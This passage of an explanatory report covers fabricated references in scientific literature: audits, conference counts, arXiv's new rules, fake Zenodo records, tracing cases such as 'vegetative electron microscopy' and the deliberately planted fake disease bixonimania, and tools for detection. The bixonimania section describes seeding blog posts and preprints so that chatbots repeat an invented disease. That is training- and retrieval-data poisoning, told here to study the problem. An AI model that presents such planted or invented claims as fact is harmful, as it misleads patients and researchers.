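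Much of the gap between the two audits' estimates probably comes from the identifiers, since an invented reference may not have one. Both audits found that fabricated references are becoming more common, so the rise is much better established than the actual rate. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Neither audit proves that a model wrote any particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues mention paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers, as another possible source.

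### From 17% to 0.14%

Errors in reading a paper can look like fabrication. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 recent arXiv surveys about language models could not be traced to any existing work. İlter re-examined the data after a reader asked how this figure fit with the paper's own breakdown of errors. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the figure at 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%.

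The first version had taken the references from PDF files. Spaces often disappear when software extracts text from a PDF, and İlter's program then treated the text after a DOI as part of the DOI, so a valid identifier looked like an invented one. The program extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second version, İlter read the source files that the authors had submitted. He traced 731 of the 939 supposed phantoms to an entry in those files, and none of them was a fabrication.

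The 13 actual fabrications were hard to catch automatically. Nine combined parts of real publications with invented parts, much like the references Niimi got from GPT-4.1. Two of the nine had the correct arXiv identifier for the work they distorted, so anyone who clicked the link would have found a real paper on the right subject. One gave Self-Refine, a known 2023 method, an invented list of authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Another fabricated reference listed "The AI Guy" as an author. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

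İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% for the share of references that are fabricated, which is below the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv. But the interval is calculated as if each reference were independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. One more paper with as many fabrications as the worse of these two would have raised the rate by half.

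The audit by Zhao and colleagues is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake. They took the references from source files for 60.9% of the arXiv papers, and any extraction error that occurs at a constant rate cancels out when they subtract the earlier rate. A tool that checks one paper at a time can't make this correction. Badalova and Mayr tested five such tools on 104 references, 33 of which had something wrong. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 correct ones.

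### Most affected papers have only a few

Zhao and colleagues also examined whether a small number of very bad papers explain the rise. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched grew by 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to 10% unmatched grew by 3.6 points. Most of the growth on arXiv is apparently in papers that look normal and contain one or a few false references. This pattern would be expected if authors took a list of references from a model, most of them real, and did not check each one. Even the worst of İlter's surveys fits this pattern, with 7 fabrications among 336 references.

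On SSRN, by contrast, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched grew by 2.0 percentage points. If those papers had reference lists of average length, they alone would raise the unmatched rate by at least one percentage point, about half of the 1.91% excess. A fairly small group of heavily fabricated papers may therefore account for much of that excess on SSRN, although Zhao and colleagues reject a "few bad apples" explanation for all four collections.

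Researchers who cite nonexistent work tend to have less experience. On arXiv, last authors on papers with such citations had 62% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of false references than large ones. The false references often credit well-known people. When a listed author matched a real researcher, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. Training data that includes these papers would therefore credit prominent researchers with work they never did.

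### Counts at conferences

Computer science researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which choose papers by peer review. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. GPTZero's staff confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned.

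Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the 100 citations as wholly invented and 27 as a mixture of real and invented details. Four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. In one accepted paper, the first author of a cited work was listed as "Firstname Lastname". Ansari did all the classification himself, so the exact split is uncertain, particularly as İlter traced most of his cases back to real works.

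One of the 100 false references may have had an earlier source. It cites a nonexistent 2022 paper, "Neuralrgb-d", and the same reference had appeared in the first version of an arXiv preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from that preprint during training and then reproduced it. If so, the reference passed from the preprint into a model and back into the literature. But the NeurIPS authors could have copied it from the preprint themselves, or a chatbot with web search could have found it there.

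The rate for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, is much higher. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* reports that investigators checked 300 of about 20,000 submissions and found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them. If the 300 were a random sample, about 4,000 submissions would be affected. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1% at NeurIPS, which covers accepted papers, because the ICLR papers were still under review and a selective conference rejects most submissions.

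*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* examined the proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. It found no untraceable citations in 2021, before ChatGPT, and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to acknowledge their use of AI, but none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations.

Fabricated references can evidently end up with matching documents online. One of the 38 titles turned up on ResearchGate, where researchers can upload papers without any checks. Somebody had uploaded a document with that title on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline. It had bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. The same user has since uploaded 40 similar papers.

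Other computing conferences show the same increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 2024 and 2025 papers from three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Nearly 300 papers had at least one hallucinated citation, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers. The numbers are smaller in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at the SIGCSE Technical Symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

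| Papers | Number checked | With at least one fabricated reference | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | part of 2.5 million | 0.2% | Badalova and Mayr |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | 4,841 | 1.1% | Ansari |
| Four high-performance computing conferences, 2025 | 353 | 3.7% | *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* |
| arXiv surveys on language models, 2025–26 | 50 | 8% | İlter |
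| ICLR 2026, submitted | 300 | 20% | *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* |

The table does not show which fields are most careless, because the investigators used different tools and definitions, and a survey with hundreds of references has more chances to include a false one than a short conference paper has. It is also unclear how long the increase will last. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* reports failed attempts to get ChatGPT 5 to invent a complete reference, and predicts that such references will disappear as models improve. Published counts have kept rising so far, but they lag behind the models by months or more.

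### What moderators and journals catch

At arXiv, volunteer moderators assess each submission with help from automated screening. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the hallucination rate in these manuscripts had reached 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check references, so they were probably reacting to other faults that tend to accompany false references. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations get through moderation.

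Journals don't reliably remove hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Journals may do somewhat better than this suggests, because the comparison leaves out preprints they rejected, and some unmatched references may be real works that editors were right to keep. A journal's prestige offers limited protection. In PubMed Central, the rate of hallucinated references was clearly higher in the lowest-impact journals and lower in the highest-impact ones, but across the broad middle it varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend.

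### arXiv's new rules

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The latest figure came with almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Over the past year or so, arXiv has tightened its rules several times:

- On October 31, 2025, it announced that it would no longer take unpublished review and position papers in computer science. The Decoder reports that arXiv does not consider this a new rule, since it never officially accepted such papers and moderators had let them in at their own discretion.
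- Since January 21, 2026, an academic email address is no longer enough for a new author, who now needs an endorsement from an established one, as the 404 Media journalist Gault (2026) describes. The chatbot in Ginsparg's hiking-trail experiment had recommended registering with exactly such an address.
- Since February 1, 2026, every paper must include a full English version. Slator gives one reason: the moderators may not be able to read the original language.
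- In May 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. After the ban, their papers must pass peer review before arXiv will host them.
- Since October 1, 2026, an author may submit only two new papers per calendar month and have no more than three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" before it imposes a ban, according to its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence includes references to nonexistent papers and comments that the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Leftover comments are easy to recognize, but nonexistent references take more work to confirm because checking tools also flag many real ones. Research integrity experts welcomed the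 ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. The submission cap should help with that. It will probably do less to reduce false references, because most of the affected papers on arXiv have only a few, and an author who submits one careless paper a year will never reach the limit.

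### AI-written papers and fabricated papers

The first of these rules rested on arXiv's impression that models were writing many of the review papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested this by running Pangram, a commercial detector, on the titles and abstracts of a sample of papers. The table gives the share of computer science papers that Pangram classified as machine-generated.

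| Type of paper | 2023 | 2025 | Estimated number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and position papers | 7.4% | 43.3% | 4,783 |
| Other papers | 2.7% | 23.3% | 26,801 |

A second method, based on the adjectives in the abstracts, gave lower figures for 2025: 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers. By either method, arXiv was right that reviews are more often machine-written. But other papers are so much more common that almost six times as many of them are machine-written. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. The rule also affects some fields much more than others, since reviews and position papers make up 49% of the papers in Computers and Society but only 2% in Computer Vision.

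Elazar and Antoniak's criticism is reasonable, but they had data only on papers that arXiv posted. Moderators also have to read the papers they reject, and if a large share of those were reviews, the rule could save more time than one would estimate from the posted papers.

These percentages do not measure fabrication, or even how many papers a model wrote in full. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full texts of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it classified only 57.9% as machine-generated, so many authors may have used a model mainly for the abstract. AI writing appears to be far more common than proven fabrication. Pangram flagged nearly a quarter of ordinary computer science abstracts in 2025, while GPTZero confirmed a false reference in about 1% of NeurIPS papers that year.

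The rest may still contain fabrications, because a lookup can catch an invented title but not invented data or a term that refers to nothing. Zhao and colleagues think real references that don't support the claims they accompany are a more common problem, and no reliable method yet exists for finding those at scale.

### The Zenodo records

Some fabricated papers don't pass through any review. CERN's repository Zenodo gives each upload a DOI immediately. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, two journal titles that had turned up alongside models' default names. Of the 1,661 records they found, six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 were attributed to journals that don't exist. Neither title has a publisher on record or an entry in Crossref, the main registry of scholarly publications.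 Both have websites, though, and one of the sites uses the serial number of a real Chinese journal.

The records also have false dates. Whoever uploads a paper to Zenodo enters the publication date, but the DOI system's server records when it registers the DOI, and the uploader can't change that. The stated dates run from 2020 to 2023, while the server timestamps put 99% of the registrations in March and April 2026. Brzozowski and Chung regard this difference as proof of backdating. By itself it would not be, since a researcher who uploads an old article also enters an old date. The other evidence makes an innocent explanation very unlikely. The journals are fictitious, none of the 1,655 records links to a publisher's version, and uploads jumped from one or two a month to 991 in March and 666 in April, or about 27 a day. (The two months add up to slightly more than the total.)

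The most frequent author is Elena Vasquez, with 77 records, although Brzozowski and Chung had not searched for that name. Their evidence concerns the journals, dates and authors. They did not check the papers' claims, but papers produced at this rate and attributed to invented journals are unlikely to report real research.

As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of the 1,655 records, and the "cited by" lists of the real papers they cite did not yet include them. Semantic Scholar does list two other papers of this type by "Elara Voss", the default name in GPT. The Zenodo records have valid DOIs, so any service that collects DOI data can pick them up. Because of the false dates, a developer who filtered a training corpus by stated publication date to keep only text from before ChatGPT would mistake many of these papers for human work.

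## How a nonsense term and a fake disease spread

Researchers and journalists have traced how a few inventions spread from one text to another, which counts of false references can't show. These inventions include a laboratory technique that doesn't exist, an eye disease that a research team made up on purpose, and a journal article that its supposed author never wrote. The strength of the evidence for copying between people, retrieval by chatbots and learning by models during training varies a lot from case to case.

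### Where "vegetative electron microscopy" came from

In November 2022, a Russian chemist using the pseudonym "Paralabrax clathratus" noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. The chemist posted a comment on PubPeer, a forum where readers discuss published papers, and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent research. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found more papers with the phrase, most of which had authors from Iran. By February 2025 there were nearly two dozen such papers, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Snoswell and colleagues of Queensland University of Technology put the number at 22 that April.

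Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a bad scan. In a two-column article from 1959, the word "vegetative" is opposite "electron microscopy". The left column discusses the "vegetative cell wall" of a bacterium, and the right column describes an effect examined "by means of electron microscopy". Software that reads straight across the page joins the words into "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues trace the phrase to scans of two 1950s articles in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

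Readers commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggested a simpler explanation for the Iranian papers. The Persian words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single letter in Persian script, which has one dot under it in the first word and two in the second. A misplaced dot or a careless translation is therefore enough to turn "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, into "vegetative electron microscopy". The first two of these papers that Snoswell and colleagues mention date from 2017 and 2019, and both have the phrase in English captions or abstracts.

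Snoswell and colleagues accept both explanations and call the combination a remarkable coincidence. The translation error alone is probably enough to explain the phrase's appearance in the papers. When the publisher MDPI corrected one article, it changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy", as one would expect if the authors had meant the standard technique. The scans are still relevant to language models because they are another way the phrase may have reached the web.

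Either way, the error is older than today's AI writing. Magazinov speculated that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the 1959 scan and put it into generated text, which a network of fraudsters in Iran then plagiarized. This could explain some later papers, but it probably doesn't explain one from 2017, three years before OpenAI released GPT-3. Translation software is a more likely source of the error in the early papers. A commenter on the article described a similar case, in which machine translation sometimes rendered a Chinese slogan about cultivating morality and educating people as "Khalid ents".

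The errors in the 22 papers are also not independent of one another. The wastewater paper matched a 2022 Persian-language advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered authorship for sale. Fraud investigators treat an odd phrase shared by several papers as a possible sign of a paper mill, and a mill that reuses its text will repeat its errors. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases".

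### Elsevier's defence

Another of the papers appeared in February 2024 in *Industrial Crops and Products*, an Elsevier journal where the senior author is an editor. The paper reports using vegetative electron microscopy to study cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup. When Retraction Watch asked about the wording, Elsevier replied that the editor-in-chief took it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and was content with it.

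Bacteriologists use "vegetative" to describe a growing cell, as opposed to a spore, which is why the word occurs in the 1950s articles. But bacterial cellulose is a material that cells secrete, not a cell, and Magazinov ridiculed the idea that it counts as a vegetative structure. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

The defence could have done more damage than the original mistake. It would have given a meaningless phrase a definition and a large publisher's backing, and anyone who later questioned the phrase in another paper could have been referred to both. Independent use is a good test of a term partly because a publisher defending a paper can always supply a meaning afterwards.

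### What the completion test found

Snoswell and colleagues wanted to know why the phrase became more common in the 2020s, so they tested whether language models had learned it. They gave each model "snippets of the original papers" and checked whether it continued with the nonsense phrase or something more sensible.

GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", unlike two older models, GPT-2 and Google's BERT. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both released in 2024.

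This is better evidence that a model learned the phrase in training than most chatbot answers are, because GPT-3 had no web search and could not have looked it up. GPT-3 is also unlikely to have produced the phrase by chance, since "scanning electron microscopy" is far more common in real papers.

How much the test shows beyond that depends on the snippets. "The original papers" could mean the scanned articles from the 1950s or the later papers that used the phrase as a technique. If a snippet came from a 1950s article and stopped just after "vegetative", the correct continuation would be "cell wall", so a model that produced "electron microscopy" would almost certainly have learned the misread page. If the snippet came from a later paper's methods section, the model may have memorized that passage without being likely to use the phrase anywhere else. And if the phrase had occurred earlier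 in the snippet, the model could have repeated it from there. In all of these cases, the test measured only whether the model completed the phrase, not whether it would treat the technique as real.

### Why the researchers suspect Common Crawl

The researchers inferred the phrase's source by comparing what is publicly known about each model's training data, not by searching a training corpus. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not include Common Crawl, but more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from it, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*. Witzenberger, one of the three researchers, told Freethink, in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, that the phrase's absence from older models shows roughly when the contamination happened. Other developers also use Common Crawl,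 which could explain why another company's model learned the phrase.

That is a reasonable inference, but the corpus was not the only difference between these models. GPT-3 is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorize more rare text, so GPT-2 might have failed to learn the phrase even from the same data. BERT is designed to fill in missing words rather than continue a text, so it makes an awkward comparison. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on books and Wikipedia. A search of Common Crawl for the years before 2020 would be more convincing, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that the archive is millions of gigabytes and that few researchers outside large technology companies have the computers to search it.

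GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it can't have learned the phrase from the wastewater paper or any other paper from 2022. It could only have learned it from the scans, the 2017 and 2019 papers, and any copies of these that were online. GPT-3 therefore seems to have picked up the phrase from very few documents. But if the prompts came from those same documents, the test made it as easy as possible for GPT-3 to reproduce the phrase.

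The 2024 models could have learned the phrase from more sources, including some that exposed the error. By then the PubPeer comments were online, and the Spanish newspaper *El País* had mentioned the phrase in 2023. Commenters also found a 2020 paper that has the phrase in the web version of its abstract but not in the PDF, so a crawler that copies web pages collects an error that readers of the PDF never see.

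### Is it a "digital fossil"?

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", meaning an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce and that is nearly impossible to remove. They note that a developer could filter out every document containing the phrase, but this would also remove articles that explain the mistake, such as theirs.

The word "fossil" fits the phrase in GPT-3, which nobody retrained. The claim that the phrase is permanent is less secure, because it rests on models from 2024 and earlier. The phrase has since become well known as an error, so newer corpora contain more explanations of it.

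It is also unclear whether models have helped the phrase spread. Someone who wrote it in 2024 could have mistranslated the Persian, copied an earlier paper or used a chatbot, and the result would look the same in print. Twenty-two papers are too few to distinguish these explanations by counting, and the fact that a model produces the phrase does not show that any author got it from one.

### How to make up a disease

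The fake disease bixonimania is a better-documented case, because its inventor, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, planned it. She teaches students in medicine and psychology, and few of them understood where a language model's information comes from. She told the journalist Rachel Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted an example that could be traced from a loose mention of a condition to a full-blown disease in the models.

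She assumed that commercial models depend on Common Crawl and that text from universities and named researchers would carry more weight, so she invented a researcher and a university. In March 2024, two posts about the disease appeared on the blogging site Medium. Two preprints followed in April and May. She expected some filter to keep the preprints out and thought even the blog posts were probably too few to have any effect.

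The preprints contained many warnings that they were fake. The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates as "lying loser". At least one preprint included the sentence "This entire paper is made up", and Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the methods section also described the 50 participants as made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory. The listed funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation and, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

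### What the chatbots answered, and when

Chatbots were already discussing the disease in April 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives three examples from a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

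These dates nearly rule out training as the source. The blog posts were only weeks old, too recent for a model already in use to have trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model that April, was trained on text up to December 2023, before anyone had published anything about bixonimania. Copilot is built around Bing search, so it very probably found the posts by searching, as chatbots later found Germain's page about hot dogs. Gemini could also search.

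Some of the answers may have been guesses. Some questions asked about bixonimania by name, and others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Given the name and a list of symptoms, a model could have produced a plausible reply without any source, as Jung and Gonen's models did for thousands of nonexistent concepts. ChatGPT may well have done this, since OpenAI offered web browsing only to paying users at the time. Gemini is less likely to have guessed its answer, unless the question mentioned blue light, because nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests blue light.

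Osmanovic Thunström's own questions were harder to answer by guessing because she began with symptoms and did not name the disease. The chatbot first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out and said that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and was considering glasses that block blue light. The chatbot then suggested several other conditions, including hyperpigmentation, and eventually bixonimania. A model can't arrive at an invented name by chance, so the name must have come from a text about the disease.

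It is unclear whether the chatbot learned the text in training or retrieved it through a search. Osmanovic Thunström does not give a date for this conversation, but if it took place in spring 2024, the chatbot must have searched. Smithsonian magazine and Feltman both say that chatbots could still have suggested the disease in 2025. By then developers had released models with training data from after the posts, so those answers could have come from training or retrieval.

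Osmanovic Thunström takes the results mainly as showing how material gets into training data when no filter stops it, although she also mentions that chatbots use live information from the internet. The April answers don't support the point about filters, because filtering a training corpus doesn't affect pages that a chatbot looks up.

The answers are also weaker evidence that chatbots overlooked the jokes than most retellings suggest. The first preprint came out in the same month as the answers, and the second did not appear until May. A chatbot that found only the blog posts may never have had the jokes about the Starship Enterprise or the "lying loser" in its input.

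### From preprint to journal

People also missed the jokes. Three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India cited the preprints as real sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal. Their article described bixonimania as an emerging condition involving pigmentation around the eyes. The journal retracted the article after the hoax came out, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

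Presumably the authors had not read the preprint's methods section and the reviewers had not looked it up, since anyone who had read it would have known not to cite the preprint. A chatbot with web search could have suggested the preprints to the authors.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the *Cureus* article made chatbots more confident about the disease by giving it a peer-reviewed source. Search engines and chatbots may well favour such sources, but she does not describe comparing answers from before and after the article. The preprint server took both preprints down in April 2026, about two years after they appeared. By then the hoax was famous, and bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page. A crawler collecting pages today will probably find much more text about the hoax than text presenting the disease as real.

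### An article that Ben Williamson did not write

In December 2025, Ben Williamson was handling a manuscript for the academic journal he edits when he found a reference to an article under his name that he had never written. The manuscript cited it as "Education governance and datafication," *European Educational Research Journal*, 2021, volume 20, pages 279–296. Williamson has published in that journal and does work on all three subjects in the title.

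In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) recounts searching for the title online. The first result had a different year, a different journal (*Education and Information Technologies*) and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, a real colleague with whom he has written other work. By the time Tay (2025) examined the reference in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Google Scholar listed 43 citations to it.

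Google Scholar helps such references spread. It extracts the reference list from each paper in its index and tries to match every entry to a document. If it can't find one, it may create a record with "[CITATION]" in front of the title and a count of the papers that cite the work. These records are useful for real works that are only available in print, but a record for an invented work looks like evidence that the work exists, and its count rises when another paper cites it. Tay suspects that several papers have to cite a work before it gets a record. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not seem to create such records.

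Chatbots can make a similar mistake. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which had web search, to find the article. Its answer confidently stated that the article existed and linked to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as false because it had found a social media post by the supposed authors, but the results varied with the prompt. The free version's error is a directly observed case of retrieval, since it linked to the page it used.

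### Copied or invented again?

False references could spread by copying long before chatbots existed. Elsevier once made up an article by "Van der Geer" to show authors how to format a reference. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) reports that it had almost 400 citations by 2017, and *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) puts the count at more than 500 by 2019. Harzing investigated it and concluded that the cause was sloppy writing and sloppy quality control. Some authors had apparently left the template's example in their papers. About 40 of the citing papers came from established journals, and many of the others were conference papers.

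A single template could have supplied all of those citations, so they mostly aren't evidence that authors copied from one another. Copying between papers does happen, though. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

Tay also thinks people may have started the Williamson reference, because some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. He adds that these papers come from very poor sources and that the dates may be wrong. The 2019 date is also doubtful because the two versions of the reference that Williamson found are dated 2021 and 2022, and a paper published in 2019 could not cite either. Unless the 2019 paper cites a version with an earlier year, somebody probably backdated it, as somebody did with the Zenodo records.

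*How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models* examined 137 papers in connection with this reference. The false references combined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in different ways, and duplicates made up nearly 30% of the cases. An author who copies a reference from another paper normally copies the journal and page numbers too, so the variation suggests that models generated many of these references separately, much as GPT-4.1 did in Niimi's tests, and repeated the title because it is a predictable one for Williamson.

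Identical references do not prove copying. In the same study, an AI system wrote ten essays on datafication and school governance. Of the references in these essays, 9.2% were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson article. The system may have put that reference together again from the same likely parts.

Tay considers training an unlikely source, because references like this make up a tiny fraction of the data, but he knows of no experiment that tests it. Rarity alone may not rule training out. Niimi estimated that GPT-4.1 begins to recall real references at around 90 citations, and a false one with dozens of citations is not far below that. GPT-3 apparently learned the microscopy phrase from even fewer documents. The Van der Geer reference would suit an experiment because hundreds of papers cited it before any chatbot could have invented it. Researchers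 could turn web search off, ask models for references on scientific writing, and see whether they produce the Van der Geer reference more often than equally plausible titles that nobody has cited.

The table sets out how well the evidence supports each route in the three main cases.

| Case | Spread among people | Retrieval by chatbots | Learning in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Very likely, through paper mills or repeated mistranslation | Not tested | Strong evidence for GPT-3; the role of Common Crawl is an inference |
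| Bixonimania | One journal article, perhaps with a chatbot's help | Very likely for Copilot and Gemini in April 2024 | Practically ruled out for April 2024, possible for later answers |
| "Education governance and datafication" | Likely for some of the identical versions | Observed in ChatGPT | Possible, but nobody has separated it from fresh invention |

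## Detecting machine-written papers and invented terms

A chemist spotted "vegetative electron microscopy" by reading one paper closely, and Williamson came across his nonexistent article by chance. People can't read the whole literature closely, so investigators use software to pick out papers to examine. They use four main methods.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
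| Phrase lists | The text of papers and a list of known bad phrases | Papers that contain a listed phrase | Misses any phrase that nobody has listed |
| Excess vocabulary | Word counts from many papers over many years | An estimate of how many papers had AI help | Relies on a guess about how people would write today without AI |
| Document classifiers | One text at a time | A score for that text | Produces many false alarms when the target is rare |
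| Checks of outside facts | References, authors, journals and dates | Items with no matching record, or a conflicting one | Flags real items that the databases lack, and passes false claims with real references |

### Phrase lists

Paraphrasing software replaces words with synonyms so that plagiarism checkers no longer detect a copied passage. It also replaces words inside technical terms, so "random forest", a statistical method, becomes "irregular timberland", and "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness". Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) named these substitutes "tortured phrases". They found the first few by chance and used them to find more.

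In May 2021 they searched Dimensions, a large database of research papers, for 30 such phrases. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches of any journal. Its median time from submission to acceptance had dropped from 108 days for its early 2020 volumes to 25 days for its early 2021 volumes, so its peer review had probably become less careful.

One paper in the journal cited works that Cabanac and colleagues could not find, including one on the "counterfeit neural organization", which should read "artificial neural network". That reference was probably real but had gone through the paraphrasing software with the rest of the paper. A reference that matches no real work was therefore not necessarily invented by a language model.

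Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener now automates the search. Cabanac reports in *Problematic Paper Screener* that the tool goes through 130 million publications every week and has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* that its list of tortured phrases had grown to more than 7,000 by 2025.

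A single match is weak evidence because some of the listed phrases also have legitimate uses. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists "brain organization", which can be a garbled "neural network", and reports 25,353 papers that match it, but neuroscientists also use the phrase to mean the organization of the brain. "Corvus corone" may stand for a computing method called the crow search algorithm, but it is also the Latin name of the carrion crow. Some entries reduce false matches by requiring the normal term as well, so "bosom" counts only in a paper that also contains "breast".

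The Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* displays only papers with at least five listed phrases or one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". These make up 3% of all papers with a match, and someone still has to read them. The essay *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* quotes so many tortured phrases that its author expects the Screener to flag it.

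Searches for listed phrases also make technical errors. Clausse and colleagues wrote a second search program and compared it with the Screener on articles from the publisher Hindawi. In the first 200 results they analyzed, they counted 48 false positives and 52 false negatives. Some occurred because of how the database indexes special characters and figures, and others because the new program skips tables, figures and references. These counts measure only how reliably the programs find the phrases, not how many of the articles are fraudulent.

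It is harder to tell how much the list itself leaves out, but it may well be missing most tortured phrases. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) read a random sample of 101 papers for *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* and found tortured phrases in two, or about 1 in 50. The Screener found nine more such papers among the 7,375 search results from which they had drawn the sample, or about 1 in 800. Two papers are very few to generalize from, and most of the 7,375 were about other subjects.

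The public list of tortured phrases also covers some fields better than others. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports that only 42 of the list's 6,545 phrases relate to the humanities and social sciences. One is "electronic democratic framework", which replaces "electronic voting machine". A low number of matches in sociology is therefore weak evidence that few sociology papers contain tortured phrases.

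The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that users report phrases and the administrators add the most promising ones to the list. The list therefore always lags behind the literature. It will probably also detect a shrinking share of bad papers, because current language models usually keep terms like "random forest" when they reword a paper.

### Excess vocabulary

Language models also overuse certain ordinary words, such as "delve" and "underscore". A single "delve" doesn't prove that a model was used, because people used the word long before ChatGPT. But when a word suddenly becomes many times more common across the literature, researchers can use the excess to estimate how many papers had help from a model.

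They first need to choose the words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, did this with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed:

1. They identified about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024.
2. Starting with the largest increases, they set aside words with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones.
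3. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They kept only those of the 50 words that ChatGPT used significantly more often than the human authors had.

This left 21 words. The third step removed "mash", for example, which had become ten times as common for no clear reason but which ChatGPT does not overuse.

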